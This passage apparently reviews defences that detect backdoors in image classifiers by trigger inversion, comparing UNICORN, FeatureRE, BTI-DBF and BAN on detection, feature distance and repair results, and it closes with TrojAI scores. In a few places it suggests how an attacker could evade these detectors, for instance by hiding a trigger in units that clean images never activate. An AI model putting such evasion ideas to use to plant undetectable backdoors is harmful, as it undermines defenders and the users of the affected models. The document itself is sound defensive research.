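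With a detection threshold of 90%, UNICORN identified 19 of 20 ResNet18 models backdoored with a patch, all 20 with the 1977 filter and 18 of 20 with WaNet. It wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models. Five of the 88 success rates, including those for WaNet on two networks, fall below 90%, so models with those scores would pass as clean.

The paper doesn't compare UNICORN with FeatureRE, but the two papers report identical detection figures for K-arm and TABOR on these three attacks, which suggests that they used the same models. If so, UNICORN found 57 of the 60 backdoored models and FeatureRE found 56, each with one false alarm, so UNICORN's more elaborate search made almost no difference to detection, at least on this architecture. UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

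The eight attacks also do not include the input-aware attack, though FeatureRE had detected 19 of 20 models backdoored with it. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) later found that, for this attack, the images UNICORN recovered were far from the real triggered images in feature space.

### Removing the hidden-layer constraint

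Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of disentanglement by running the search with and without it on EfficientNetB0, a compact image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Trigger | Planted | Recovered without disentanglement | Recovered with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.92 | 68.08 | 98.95 |
| Blend | 99.70 | 64.64 | 97.89 |
| SIG | 98.71 | 68.78 | 95.99 |
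| 1977 filter | 98.46 | 63.20 | 92.42 |
| Kelvin filter | 99.31 | 55.42 | 95.54 |
| Moon filter | 98.67 | 70.50 | 91.41 |
| WaNet | 98.69 | 58.82 | 85.93 |
| BppAttack | 99.18 | 70.54 | 95.89 |

The average is 94.25% with disentanglement. Without it, the average is 64.56% according to the paper's text and 65.0% when calculated from its table. This discrepancy is negligible compared with the drop of about 29 points.

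The drop is surprisingly large, because removing a constraint can't worsen the best achievable loss on the defender's images, and the search was already minimising that loss directly. Either the optimiser got stuck, or it found changes that work on the defender's hundred images and fail on new ones. The second explanation seems more likely because splicing matches each altered image with other clean images. A hundred images give 9,900 such pairs, so the search can't rely on peculiarities of a single picture. Success rates on the defender's images would show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't report them.

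Without disentanglement, the learned transformation even seems to worsen results on simple triggers. It reaches 68.08% on the patch, well below the 92.40% that Neural Cleanse achieved with no transformation, although the Neural Cleanse result was on ResNet18.

Disentanglement alone isn't enough either. Adding it to Neural Cleanse raised success on the 1977 filter from 63.63% to 70.35%, and detection accuracy from 52.5% to 55.0%, which is one more correct verdict out of 40. A static pattern can't express a filter, however well the search constrains the hidden activations. UNICORN needs both the learned transformation, to represent the trigger, and the hidden-layer constraint, to choose among the many transformations that fool the model.

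### How closely do the hidden activations match?

A recovered trigger can succeed on almost every image without resembling the planted one. In *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, Sun and Kolter (2023) call a trigger successful if it has a high attack success rate and faithful if it is close to the true trigger, for example in appearance. They point out that minimising the target-class loss alone produces adversarial noise, which can be successful without being faithful.

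Wang and colleagues accept that their recovered triggers may differ from the planted ones. They attribute this to the attacks, since a backdoored model often responds to triggers that only resemble the one it learned. In their pictures from an ImageNet model, the recovered patch is yellow and in the upper right corner, like the planted one. For filters, warps and quantisation, the recovered change covers the whole image, as the planted one does, but it is hard to tell from a picture whether such a faint change is the right one.

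A better test, in the paper's appendix, measures the cosine similarity between the hidden activations produced by the recovered trigger and those produced by the planted one, again on EfficientNetB0. The similarity is 0.88 for the patch, 0.80 for WaNet, 0.72 for the 1977 filter and 0.69 for BppAttack. A cosine of 0.69 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so the BppAttack match is fairly loose.

These similarity values don't follow the success rates. BppAttack has the lowest similarity of the four attacks but a success rate of 95.89%, while WaNet has a similarity of 0.80 and a success rate of only 85.93%. This is only an illustration from four attacks on one architecture, but it shows that a defender can't infer a close match from a high success rate.

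The similarities are hard to interpret without a baseline. Activations in image classifiers are mostly positive, so even unrelated images can have a cosine similarity well above zero. A comparison with ordinary pictures of the target class would show how much of the 0.69 comes from the trigger. Cosine similarity also depends on the scale of each unit.

Changes in similarity between settings are more informative, because the baseline should stay roughly the same. When Wang and colleagues loosened the disentanglement limit from 0.5 to 5, the similarity fell from 0.88 to 0.62 for the patch and from 0.69 to 0.49 for BppAttack. A loss of 5 corresponds to a probability of 0.7% for the target class, so the looser limit barely constrains the search. The hidden-layer constraint evidently makes the recovered trigger both more similar to the planted one and more successful.

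The planted patch is 3×3 pixels, or 0.9% of a CIFAR-10 image. Although it would fit within a 1% mask, the similarity is only 0.46 at a mask limit of 1% and reaches 0.88 at 10%. The learned representation seems to spread the patch over more values than it occupies in the image, or the optimiser needs a larger mask to find it. Either way, the size of UNICORN's mask is a poor guide to the size of the trigger.

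The default of 10% gives the highest similarity for all four attacks, but a defender could not have found this value the same way, because the comparison requires the planted trigger. Similarity also depends on the number of clean images. For the patch, it reaches its full value with about five images per class, while for BppAttack it rises from 0.60 with five to 0.69 with ten.

How closely the recovered trigger must match the real one depends on the defender's goal. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) notes that retraining can reduce the attack success rate below 30% even with randomly generated images in place of the trigger, as long as the defender knows the target class. Recognising triggered images as they arrive requires a much closer match. The same paper warns that when an attacker hides the trigger among the source images' own features, an imprecise search tends to recover those features instead.

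## Can the search start from benign features instead?

FeatureRE and UNICORN both search for backdoor features directly, although the defender has no example of one. The defender does have clean images with correct labels, which the defender can use to find the features the model relies on to classify clean images. Xu and colleagues take this approach in BTI-DBF (backdoor trigger inversion via decoupling benign features). Their method first learns which hidden units are benign, then looks for changes to the image that affect the others.

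### Sorting the units

BTI-DBF splits the model at the last convolutional layer and gives every activation a mask value between 0 and 1. A value near 1 marks the activation as benign, so the mask has the opposite meaning from FeatureRE's. The search for the mask solves

$$\min_{m}\ \sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(y,\ B(m\odot A(x))\big)\;-\;\ell\big(y,\ B((1-m)\odot A(x))\big)\Big],$$

where $y$ is the correct class of the clean image $x$. The mask should keep enough for the head to classify the image correctly, and the leftover activations should lead the head to a wrong answer.

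This step avoids the scale problem because a mask value is a fraction of a unit's own activation, and halving an activation has the same effect on the output however the unit is scaled. Unlike FeatureRE, it also doesn't require the defender to decide in advance how many units the backdoor may occupy.

Suppose the toy classifier has a third unit that responds only to a white square and adds to the dog logit. Clean photographs never activate it, so its mask value has no effect on either loss. BTI-DBF starts the whole mask at zero, so this value stays at zero and the mask leaves the unit out. The objective is lowest when the mask keeps units 1 and 2, which the model needs to tell cats from dogs.

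Xu and colleagues defended the method in their published replies to conference reviewers, *Author Response (Reviewer pvdL)*, writing that they assume only that backdoor features are separable from benign ones. They also claim that mask values between 0 and 1 let the method separate features, whereas earlier methods had to separate whole neurons. This second claim goes too far, because a mask value scales the picture's and the trigger's contributions to a unit's activation equally. If the picture contributes 3 and the trigger contributes 2, a mask value of 0.6 keeps 1.8 of the picture's contribution and 1.2 of the trigger's.

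### Changing everything else

With the mask fixed, BTI-DBF trains a U-Net $F$ as the trigger generator:

$$\min_{F}\ \sum_{x}\Big(\big\|m\odot\big(A(F(x))-A(x)\big)\big\|-\big\|(1-m)\odot\big(A(F(x))-A(x)\big)\big\|\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|F(x)-x\|\le\tau .$$

The generator should keep the benign activations unchanged and change the others as much as possible. If only unit $i$ changes, by $\Delta_i$, the expression in brackets equals $(2m_i-1)|\Delta_i|$. The generator therefore gains by changing units with a mask value below one half and loses by changing units with a value above it. In the three-unit example, it gains most by activating unit 3 without changing units 1 and 2, as the white square does.

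The limit $\tau$ is 0.3 by default. When an altered image exceeds it, the training step leaves out the activations and only moves the image back towards the original. The method runs 20 iterations on the mask and 30 on the generator.

Every activation vector in this step comes from an altered image, so it is reachable. But the two norms depend on scale. An attacker could enlarge a benign unit's activations until the slightest change in that unit outweighed the changes in all the others, and the generator would then learn to change almost nothing. Standardising each unit's change would prevent this, as it would in CEPA.

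### One search for all classes

Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN minimise the loss for a candidate class $c$, so they must repeat the search for other candidates. Neither formula in BTI-DBF contains a target class. The mask depends only on the correct labels, and the generator's objective depends only on distances between activations. After training the generator once, the defender runs the altered images through the model and takes the most frequent prediction as the suspected target.

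The whole search takes about 60 seconds on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues found UNICORN more than 20 times slower in the same test, and the gap widens with the number of classes. The method can also handle attacks that have no single target. When a WaNet attack made a CIFAR-10 model label each class as the next one, retraining on the triggers BTI-DBF recovered cut the attack success rate from 86.63% to 1.04%.

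However, BTI-DBF needs more data than its competitors. By default it uses 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, while FeatureRE used 100. Xu and colleagues report that results remain good with 1%, or 500 images.

The method also doesn't clearly show whether a model is backdoored. The generator's objective never requires the model to misclassify anything, and some label will be the most frequent prediction even in a clean model. Xu and colleagues' "detection success rate" is how often BTI-DBF identifies the right target in models already known to contain a backdoor, as they confirm in their replies to the reviewers.

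To see what the mask contributes, they ran the search again with every mask value set to zero, so the generator tried to change all the activations. They trained ten CIFAR-10 models with different target classes for each attack and ran each search five times per model. The table gives the percentage of the 50 trials that found the right target. Random guessing would find it 10% of the time.

| Attack | Without the benign mask | With it |
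|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 68 | 100 |
| Blend | 42 | 100 |
| WaNet | 24 | 100 |
| Input-aware | 22 | 100 |
| Clean-label | 58 | 100 |
| BppAttack | 44 | 98 |

Without the mask, the generator can score well by damaging the image's own features, which may push the image into any class. The mask helps most with the input-aware attack and WaNet. For four of the six attacks, it also brings the recovered images closer to the real triggered images in feature space, but for Blend the distance rises slightly, from 1.53 to 1.79.

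The choice of layer matters more than it did for FeatureRE. On a ResNet18, BTI-DBF found the WaNet target in 20% of trials at the 11th layer, 62% at the 13th and 100% at the 15th. It found the input-aware attack's target in only 16% of trials at the 15th layer, but in 100% at the last convolutional layer. Xu and colleagues suggest that a network needs more layers to memorise a complicated trigger. As with FeatureRE, the linear head after the last convolutional layer may also explain part of the improvement, because setting activations to zero at earlier layers can disrupt all the layers after them.

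A single search doesn't recover everything that activates the backdoor. When Xu and colleagues retrained models on the recovered triggers once, BadNets still succeeded 21.54% of the time and BppAttack 42.31%. They therefore repeat the two steps, searching the partly repaired model again and retraining on what they find. Five rounds reduced the success rates to 1.36% and 5.02%. Repeating the steps also improves their other defence, a second network that learns to undo the generator's changes and cleans incoming images before the model classifies them.

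### Why the mask fills up

In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), who did not develop BTI-DBF, found a flaw in how it learns its mask. In their tests, the mask often grew until it labelled nearly every activation benign, leaving the generator almost nothing to change. For a BadNets model, the mask values summed to 8,054 out of a maximum of 8,192.

The formula makes this likely, as a case with two classes and a linear head without biases shows. Suppose the full set of activations puts the correct class ahead by $T$. If the kept activations contribute $u$ to that lead, the leftovers contribute $T-u$, and the objective for this image is

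$$J(u)=\ln\!\big(1+e^{-u}\big)-\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(T-u)}\big),\qquad J'(u)=-\frac{1}{1+e^{u}}-\frac{1}{1+e^{T-u}}<0 .$$

The derivative is negative for every $u$, so moving evidence for the correct class into the mask always lowers the objective. The move makes the kept activations more accurate and the leftovers less accurate, and both changes reduce the objective. The BAN paper gives a slightly different explanation, in which the search optimizes only the loss for the kept activations. With a linear head, however, both losses push the mask in the same direction.

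The best mask therefore keeps every unit that helps on balance, which after training probably includes most units that respond to clean images. Only units that mislead the model on clean images are worth leaving out. A backdoor unit does this only if it is somewhat active without the trigger. If it is inactive on clean images, its mask value makes no difference, and if it also helps the model on those images, the mask keeps it.

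A backdoor can be hidden when it uses a unit that also does useful work. In the original backdoored toy classifier, for example, the white square drives the dog unit, unit 2, to 7. The classifier's clean images include a cat with activations (3, 1) and a dog with (1, 4). Averaged over these two, the objective is −0.63 if the mask keeps both units, −0.40 if it keeps only unit 2 and 0.40 if it keeps only unit 1. Keeping both is best because the model needs unit 2 to recognise dogs. The generator must then leave unit 2 unchanged, so it can't produce the white square.

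The losses in BAN's experiments fit this account. A head that receives only zeros gives every image the same scores. If those scores are roughly equal across ten classes, each class has a probability of about one tenth and the loss is about $\ln 10\approx 2.30$. The leftover activations had a loss of 2.17 for the BadNets model and 2.22 for a Blend model. These losses are high, as the formula is designed to make them, but all-zero leftovers would produce about the same. Only BppAttack's leftovers had a clearly higher loss, 2.78, which means they pushed the head's predictions away from the correct classes.

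Whether the leftovers mislead the model also depends on how much of the training data the attacker poisoned. Using the corrected objective described below, Xu, Liu and colleagues found that the leftovers' loss in BadNets models was 0.35 with 5% of the images poisoned, 2.06 with 10% and 4.27 with 50%. At 50% the backdoor is easy to separate, but the model's benign accuracy falls to 77.83%, so a competent attacker would poison less.

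### Penalising the size of the mask

The proposed correction adds a penalty on the sum of the mask values:

$$\min_{m}\ \sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(y,\ B(m\odot A(x))\big)-\ell\big(y,\ B((1-m)\odot A(x))\big)\Big]+\lambda_1\|m\|_1 .$$

A unit now has to reduce the losses by more than the penalty for keeping it. Xu, Liu and colleagues used this objective in BTI-DBF and left the generator step unchanged. For each attack, they tested both versions on 20 ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the number of models reported as backdoored.

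| Models | Original BTI-DBF | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 |
| BadNets | 5 (25%) | 18 (90%) |
| Blend | 0 (0%) | 20 (100%) |
| WaNet | 7 (35%) | 18 (90%) |
| Input-aware | 19 (95%) | 20 (100%) |
| BppAttack | 20 (100%) | 20 (100%) |

The 25% for BadNets doesn't directly contradict the 100% in the BTI-DBF paper, because naming the right target in a model known to be backdoored is easier than deciding whether there is a backdoor. The attack settings also differ. For example, the Blend trigger in BAN's models is twice as strong as the one in BTI-DBF's. *REFINE* (2025) reports that BTI-DBF effectively recovered a BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10, but that the Blend trigger it recovered differed significantly from the planted one.

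The correction had less consistent effects on larger datasets, where the researchers tested ten models per attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it raised the number of WaNet models detected from 4 to 6 but lowered the number of input-aware attack models detected from 9 to 8. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it raised the WaNet count from 6 to 9 and reduced false alarms on clean models from 3 to 0.

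It is not clear that the penalty works by separating benign features from backdoor features. With the penalty, the mask for the BadNets model shrank from 8,054 to 2,259. The activations it kept classified clean images with a loss of 0.21. The activations it left out were supposed to misclassify those images, but they did almost as well, with a loss of 0.26. Evidently the information needed to recognise an image is spread over so many units that either set is enough, and much of what the corrected mask leaves out is benign. Detection may have improved because the generator had more units to change. Even with no benign mask, BTI-DBF had identified the BadNets target in 68% of trials.

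Mask size also doesn't fully explain the original failures. Without the penalty, the mask was larger for an input-aware model (7,895) than for a WaNet model (7,703), yet the original method detected 95% of input-aware models and 35% of WaNet models. Detection may therefore depend on which units the mask leaves out as well as how many, though these mask sizes come from one model per attack.

Small changes in $\lambda_1$ can greatly change the mask's size. In one CIFAR-10 example, the mask values added up to 7,898 at $\lambda_1=0.7$, 597 at 0.8 and 22 at 0.9. At 0.9 the kept activations had a loss of 2.33, so the mask no longer kept enough to classify anything. BAN's default of 0.75 lies within this drop. A defender can find the drop by tracking the mask's size as $\lambda_1$ changes, without knowing whether the model has a backdoor, but the drop may occur at a different value in another model.

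An implementer also has to scale the penalty. Without scaling, $\lambda_1=0.1$ would add about 819 to the objective for a full mask, far more than the losses could offset. In the experiments the mask stayed almost full at that setting, so the researchers must have divided the penalty by something, perhaps the number of units.

### BAN disturbs the weights instead of the image

Xu, Liu and colleagues use the corrected mask in their own detector, also called BAN, which needs no trigger generator. It leaves clean images unchanged and disturbs the network to cause as many errors on them as possible. In a backdoored network, the easiest errors to cause should be those that use the backdoor's shortcut to the target class. A clean network has no such shortcut, so its errors should spread over many classes.

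BAN multiplies each unit's incoming weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$, so the activation becomes

$$\max\big(0,\ (1+\delta)\,w\cdot h+(1+\xi)\,b\big),\qquad |\delta|,|\xi|\le\varepsilon .$$

Every unit has its own $\delta$ and $\xi$. The search starts from random values and takes 30 gradient steps that raise the loss on clean images, keeping the values within the limit $\varepsilon$, which is 0.3 for CIFAR-10. With this limit, a unit with $w\cdot h=1.5$ and $b=0.5$ normally outputs 2, and the noise can move its output between 1.4 and 2.6. The effects accumulate from layer to layer, and too much noise would destroy the model, so the researchers use a limit of 0.1 for the ImageNet subset.

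Relative noise also avoids the scale problem, although they don't discuss this. The noise changes weights and biases in proportion to their size, so a model and its rescaled copy respond identically to the same $\delta$ and $\xi$. With a fixed limit on the change, they would not. A change of 0.05 is half of a weight of 0.1, but only a twentieth of that weight after it is rescaled by 10.

Unlike the mask alone, the noise can also expose a unit that is inactive on every clean image. If clean images give such a unit $w\cdot h=2$ and its bias is −2.4, the sum is −0.4 and the unit outputs zero. With $\delta=0.3$ and $\xi=-0.3$, the sum becomes $2.6-1.68=0.92$, which activates the unit without a trigger. This works only for units that clean images already come close to activating. If $w\cdot h$ is 0 on clean images, multiplying it changes nothing, and the negative bias keeps the unit inactive.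 An attacker might therefore be able to hide a trigger from BAN by using units that don't respond to clean images, though the noise could still affect those units through earlier layers.

Noise alone gave results that varied widely between searches, which Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute to the random starting values, so they combine the noise with the mask. BAN learns the mask on the undisturbed model, then applies the mask's complement $1-m$ to the disturbed activations, so that the head receives mainly what the mask left out. If the head then assigns many clean images to one class, BAN reports a backdoor with that class as the target. For attacks that send each class to a different target, BAN checks the predictions for each original class separately.

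In a small four-layer network backdoored with BadNets, this procedure sent 3,607 of 5,000 clean validation images to the target class. In a clean network of the same design, it sent 419 there, close to the 500 expected if predictions were spread evenly over the ten classes. Among ResNet18 models on CIFAR-10, BAN detected at least 18 of 20 for each attack in the table above.

BAN is also faster than BTI-DBF because it doesn't train a generator. On the researchers' hardware, BAN took 55.95 seconds for a CIFAR-10 model, compared with 76.90 for BTI-DBF. For the ImageNet subset, BAN took about 19 minutes, while BTI-DBF took about 97 minutes when it had to train its generator from scratch.

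Without a generator, however, the defender gets a suspected target class but no image of the trigger. BAN can still help repair the model, because the noise substitutes for triggered images. The defender retrains the model to classify clean images correctly both with and without the noise. On a BadNets model, ordinary retraining on clean images left an attack success rate of 87.81%, while retraining with the noise reduced it to 1.97%.

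## Do the recovered triggers match the planted ones?

BAN can repair a model without producing an image of the trigger, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the method recovered the trigger. Researchers can also check whether a method flags the right models, identifies the right target class, reproduces the hidden activations of the real trigger, or shows what the trigger looks like. A method can do well on one of these checks and badly on another, and papers usually report only some of them.

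Later researchers have also tested FeatureRE and UNICORN on their own models, often with much worse results than the original papers report. Developers of competing methods ran most of these tests.

### Flagging backdoored models

The BAN paper contains the broadest re-test of detection. Xu, Liu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with three architectures (ResNet18, VGG16 and DenseNet121). For each architecture, they prepared 20 clean models and 20 models for each of five attacks, making 360 models in total. Each row of the table shows how many of 60 models, 20 per architecture, each method reported as backdoored. BTI-DBF is the version with the penalty on mask size.

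| Models | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (false alarms) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| BadNets patch | 56 | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blend | 59 | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet | 34 | 27 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Input-aware | 0 | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| BppAttack | 9 | 11 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |

The paper's average accuracy, which includes correct verdicts on clean models, is 72.5% for FeatureRE, 78.61% for UNICORN, 86.39% for BTI-DBF and 97.22% for BAN. Neural Cleanse averages 60.56% because it misses almost every model backdoored with the input-aware attack or BppAttack. On the patch and Blend attacks, however, it found 115 of 120 backdoored models, compared with 114 for BAN and 94 for FeatureRE, and it raised no false alarms.

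Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that a patch leaves only weak traces in the hidden activations, and that the newer methods have extra constraints that favour strong features. This explanation doesn't fit Blend very well. In their measurements with the corrected mask, the features left over for the backdoor caused even less misclassification for Blend than for the patch, yet FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF each detected slightly more Blend models than patch models.

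On ResNet18, FeatureRE detected 14 of 20 models backdoored with a patch, 15 with WaNet and 15 with the input-aware attack. The original paper reported 20, 18 and 19. Over all five attacks, FeatureRE detected 54 of 100 backdoored models on VGG16, 76 on ResNet18 and 81 on DenseNet121. UNICORN detected about as many patch and WaNet models on ResNet18 as its developers had reported, but it flagged 6 of 20 clean models, compared with 1 of 20 in their tests.

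The settings probably explain part of the difference. Xu, Liu and colleagues found that with its default limits, FeatureRE didn't work even on the patch, so they loosened the limits. UNICORN's defaults flagged every model, including the clean ones, so they changed those too. They say they raised UNICORN's thresholds, but the ones they list look stricter than the defaults. For example, the mask may cover only 1% of the values instead of 10%. Experiments in the UNICORN paper had shown that a mask this small recovers even a small patch poorly.

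The re-test gave both methods 500 clean images, five times as many as in the original experiments, so a lack of clean images can't explain the lower scores. A different training recipe might explain FeatureRE's lower scores, because its limit on the standard deviation depends on the scale of the activations, which training affects. This explanation is less convincing for UNICORN, because its hidden-layer requirement does not depend on scale.

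Whatever the cause, the default limits did not work well on models that another group had trained. Xu, Liu and colleagues could adjust the limits because they knew which models had backdoors. A defender could train a few clean models and check whether the method reports them as clean, which would have exposed UNICORN's false alarms. Discovering that FeatureRE misses backdoors would take more work, because the defender would also have to train models with planted backdoors.

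Running time also limits what the re-test covers. Xu, Liu and colleagues estimate that FeatureRE's search takes more than two hours per class on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, or over 400 hours for one model, and they left it out of their tests on larger datasets. They multiplied the time for one class by 200, which seems to ignore FeatureRE's scheduler. With the scheduler, the original search took about two and a half hours.

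### Naming the target class

In the BTI-DBF paper, Xu, Huang and colleagues measured how often each method identified the right target class in a model known to contain a backdoor. They ran FeatureRE and UNICORN with default settings and gave every method 5% of the training set. As with BTI-DBF, they took the most frequent prediction for the recovered images as the suspected target. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would be right 10% of the time, FeatureRE identified the right class in 18% of the 50 trials for WaNet and 22% for the input-aware attack.

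These figures and the original detection rates of 90% and 95% can both be right, because the two tests measure different things. FeatureRE uses spliced activations to decide whether a model has a backdoor, so it can flag a model correctly even when its generator's images don't cause the intended misclassification. FeatureRE also records the class for which its search succeeded, but this scoring doesn't use it. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence that the recovered images are poor than that the verdicts are wrong.

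UNICORN does require the network to classify the altered image as the target class. For WaNet, it identified the correct target class in 86% of trials on CIFAR-10, but only 34% on traffic signs and 28% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. For the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, the figure was 18%. A search run separately for each class can find a successful change for several classes, especially if the limits are loose, which leaves the defender little basis for choosing the true target. This problem does not show up in UNICORN's high success rates because those are for a known target class.

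Neural Cleanse again did well on simple triggers, scoring 100% on the patch, Blend and clean-label attacks. BTI-DBF had near-perfect scores in the same test but did worse on at least one later attack, which spreads a dense pattern over the whole image. *Checkerboard* (2026), a paper on that attack, reports that the network classified BTI-DBF's altered images almost evenly across the classes, so no target class stood out.

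### Distance in feature space

Xu, Huang and colleagues also measured feature distance, the distance between the hidden activations of images with the recovered trigger and those of images with the planted one. They compared activations because comparing pixels would reject working variants of the trigger. A defender can't compute this distance or UNICORN's cosine similarity, because both require the planted trigger.

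The table gives their results for FeatureRE, together with the attack success rate that remained after they used it to repair a model.

| Dataset and attack | Right target named (%) | Feature distance | Attack success after repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets patch | 82 | 22.52 | 35.42 |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 92 | 33.10 | 40.50 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 18 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 22 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
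| CIFAR-10, BppAttack | 16 | 11.79 | 100 |
| Traffic signs, BadNets patch | 100 | 304.06 | 100 |
| Traffic signs, WaNet | 32 | 0.64 | 11.23 |
| Traffic signs, input-aware | 24 | 30.48 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet subset, Blend | 88 | 1.07 | 99.99 |
| ImageNet subset, WaNet | 34 | 0.85 | 5.39 |

A small distance does not mean that a method found the right target. FeatureRE had the largest distance in the comparison, 304.06, for the patch on traffic signs, yet it named the right class every time. For the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, its distance was only 0.13, but it named the right class in 22% of trials. Comparing different methods shows the same mismatch. For the input-aware attack on the ImageNet subset, UNICORN's images were slightly closer to the real ones than BTI-DBF's (0.27 against 0.29), but UNICORN named the right target in 32% of trials and BTI-DBF in all of them. Xu, Huang and colleagues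 noticed that some methods combine small distances with wrong targets and left the explanation to future work.

The backdoored toy classifier, with logits $2a_1$ for cat and $a_2$ for dog, suggests one explanation. The planted white square changes a cat's activations from (3, 1) to (3, 7). If a recovered trigger produces (3, 5), its distance from the planted trigger's activations is 2, but cat still wins by 6 to 5. If another produces (3, 15), its distance is 8, and dog wins by 15 to 6. Overshooting the planted trigger's activations increases the distance, but dog still wins because $a_2$ only has to be above 6.

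Raw distances also depend on the arbitrary scale of the hidden units. Rescaling unit 2 by 0.1 changes the distances of 2 and 8 to 0.2 and 0.8 without changing the model's behavior. So a distance of 0.13 in one model can't be compared with one of 22.52 in another, and part of the variation between rows of the table may just reflect how the models were trained.

Even within one model, a distance means little without knowing how far the planted trigger moves the activations. On CIFAR-10, all five competing methods had distances between 0.09 and 0.13 for the input-aware attack. If the real trigger moves the activations by only about 0.1, then a search that left every image untouched would have scored just as well. A more informative measure divides by that movement:

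$$\frac{\sum_x \big\|A(\hat T(x))-A(T(x))\big\|}{\sum_x \big\|A(x)-A(T(x))\big\|},$$

where $T$ applies the planted trigger and $\hat T$ the recovered one. The ratio is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for an unchanged image. In the toy classifier it is about 0.33 for the first recovered trigger and 1.33 for the second. Like the ratio in CEPA, it stays the same when a whole layer is rescaled by one factor, but not when units are rescaled separately.

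Comparisons between methods on the same models are more reliable because the distances share a denominator. BTI-DBF's distance for the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10 is 0.03, about a third of the smallest distance among its competitors. For WaNet it is 0.15, about half of the competitors' smallest. These results support the claim that BTI-DBF gets closer to the real trigger than the other methods, but they don't show that the trigger it recovers is close to the real one.

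### Whether a repair proves anything

On CIFAR-10, FeatureRE reduced the WaNet attack's success rate to 0.02%, even though it identified the right target in only 18% of trials. On traffic signs, it always identified the patch attack's target, but the attack still succeeded 100% of the time after the repair. The repair flips the sign of the masked units and doesn't use the generated images, so a good mask can repair a model even if the images are poor. The researchers may also have given the repair the correct target class, which would partly explain the mismatch between identification and repair.

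Xu, Liu and colleagues ran a separate repair test on ResNet18 models for CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack success rates after repair, in per cent. "Clean retraining" means training the model for 25 more epochs on 5% of the training data, with no trigger.

| Attack | No defence | Clean retraining | FeatureRE | BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.41 | 87.81 | 99.79 | 13.12 | 1.97 |
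| Blend | 100.00 | 99.99 | 39.28 | 100.00 | 4.10 |
| WaNet | 99.37 | 1.10 | 0.03 | 4.89 | 0.91 |
| Input-aware | 97.88 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 1.59 | 1.48 |
| BppAttack | 99.93 | 4.46 | 98.13 | 2.73 | 2.58 |

The average remaining success rate of 0.26% in the FeatureRE paper covers only WaNet, the input-aware attack and a colour filter, so the failures on the patch and BppAttack don't contradict it. Where the tests overlap on CIFAR-10, the results agree closely. The one clear conflict is WaNet on traffic signs, where Xu, Huang and colleagues found a remaining success rate of 11.23%. The original figure can't have been above 1.3%, because the average over five settings was 0.26%.

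The two re-tests gave very different results for the patch, 35.42% in one and 99.79% in the other. Both used FeatureRE's default settings, but the patch was a random 2×2 square in the first test and a 3×3 pattern in the second. Xu, Liu and colleagues had already found that FeatureRE didn't detect the patch in their models with these defaults, so it isn't surprising that the repair also failed.

Clean retraining alone removes WaNet, the input-aware attack and most of BppAttack. If WaNet disappears after a defender retrains on recovered triggers, that is therefore almost no evidence that the triggers were right. FeatureRE's result on WaNet is better evidence because flipping signs involves no retraining. For methods that do retrain, the patch and Blend are the informative cases. BTI-DBF left Blend at 100% here, compared with 7.92% in its developers' test, though the Blend trigger in the BAN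 models is twice as strong.

Clean retraining is less effective on other networks. On a Swin Transformer, a transformer-based image classifier, the input-aware attack still had a success rate of 54.63% after clean retraining. The rate was 61.16% after BTI-DBF and 9.8% after BAN.

*Isolate Trigger* reports that more precise recovery goes with better detection and better repair. That may be true on average, but the paper also reports successful repair using random images in place of the trigger, so knowing the target class alone can be enough for a good repair.

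Cleaning incoming images should depend more on a close match, because the defender has to undo the trigger itself. When Xu, Huang and colleagues cleaned images with BTI-DBF's second network, the CIFAR-10 patch succeeded 1.23% of the time and Blend 1.00%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 2.5 points for the patch and 4 for Blend. They also treated an image as triggered if cleaning changed its predicted class. Depending on the attack, this caught 89% to 99% of the triggered images, and 92% to 93% of the images it flagged contained a trigger.

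*REFINE*, which proposes a defence without trigger inversion, is less favourable to BTI-DBF. It reports that the method's inaccurate Blend trigger also left Blend images poorly cleaned. Its evidence is a set of example pictures, whereas the BTI-DBF paper measures success over a test set, so the disagreement may come from the choice of examples or from different settings.

### Results from the TrojAI programme

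TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, provides a more neutral test. From 2020, teams submitted detectors, and separate evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in these competitions.

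Detectors are scored by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Over the first four image-classification rounds, in 2020 and 2021, the team led by Purdue University scored between 0.90 and 0.92. SRI International scored 0.88 to 0.93 in the three of these rounds for which the report lists its results, while Indiana University scored 0.61 to 0.71. An AUC of 0.90 is good, but it means that, on average, one clean model in ten still ranks above a backdoored one.

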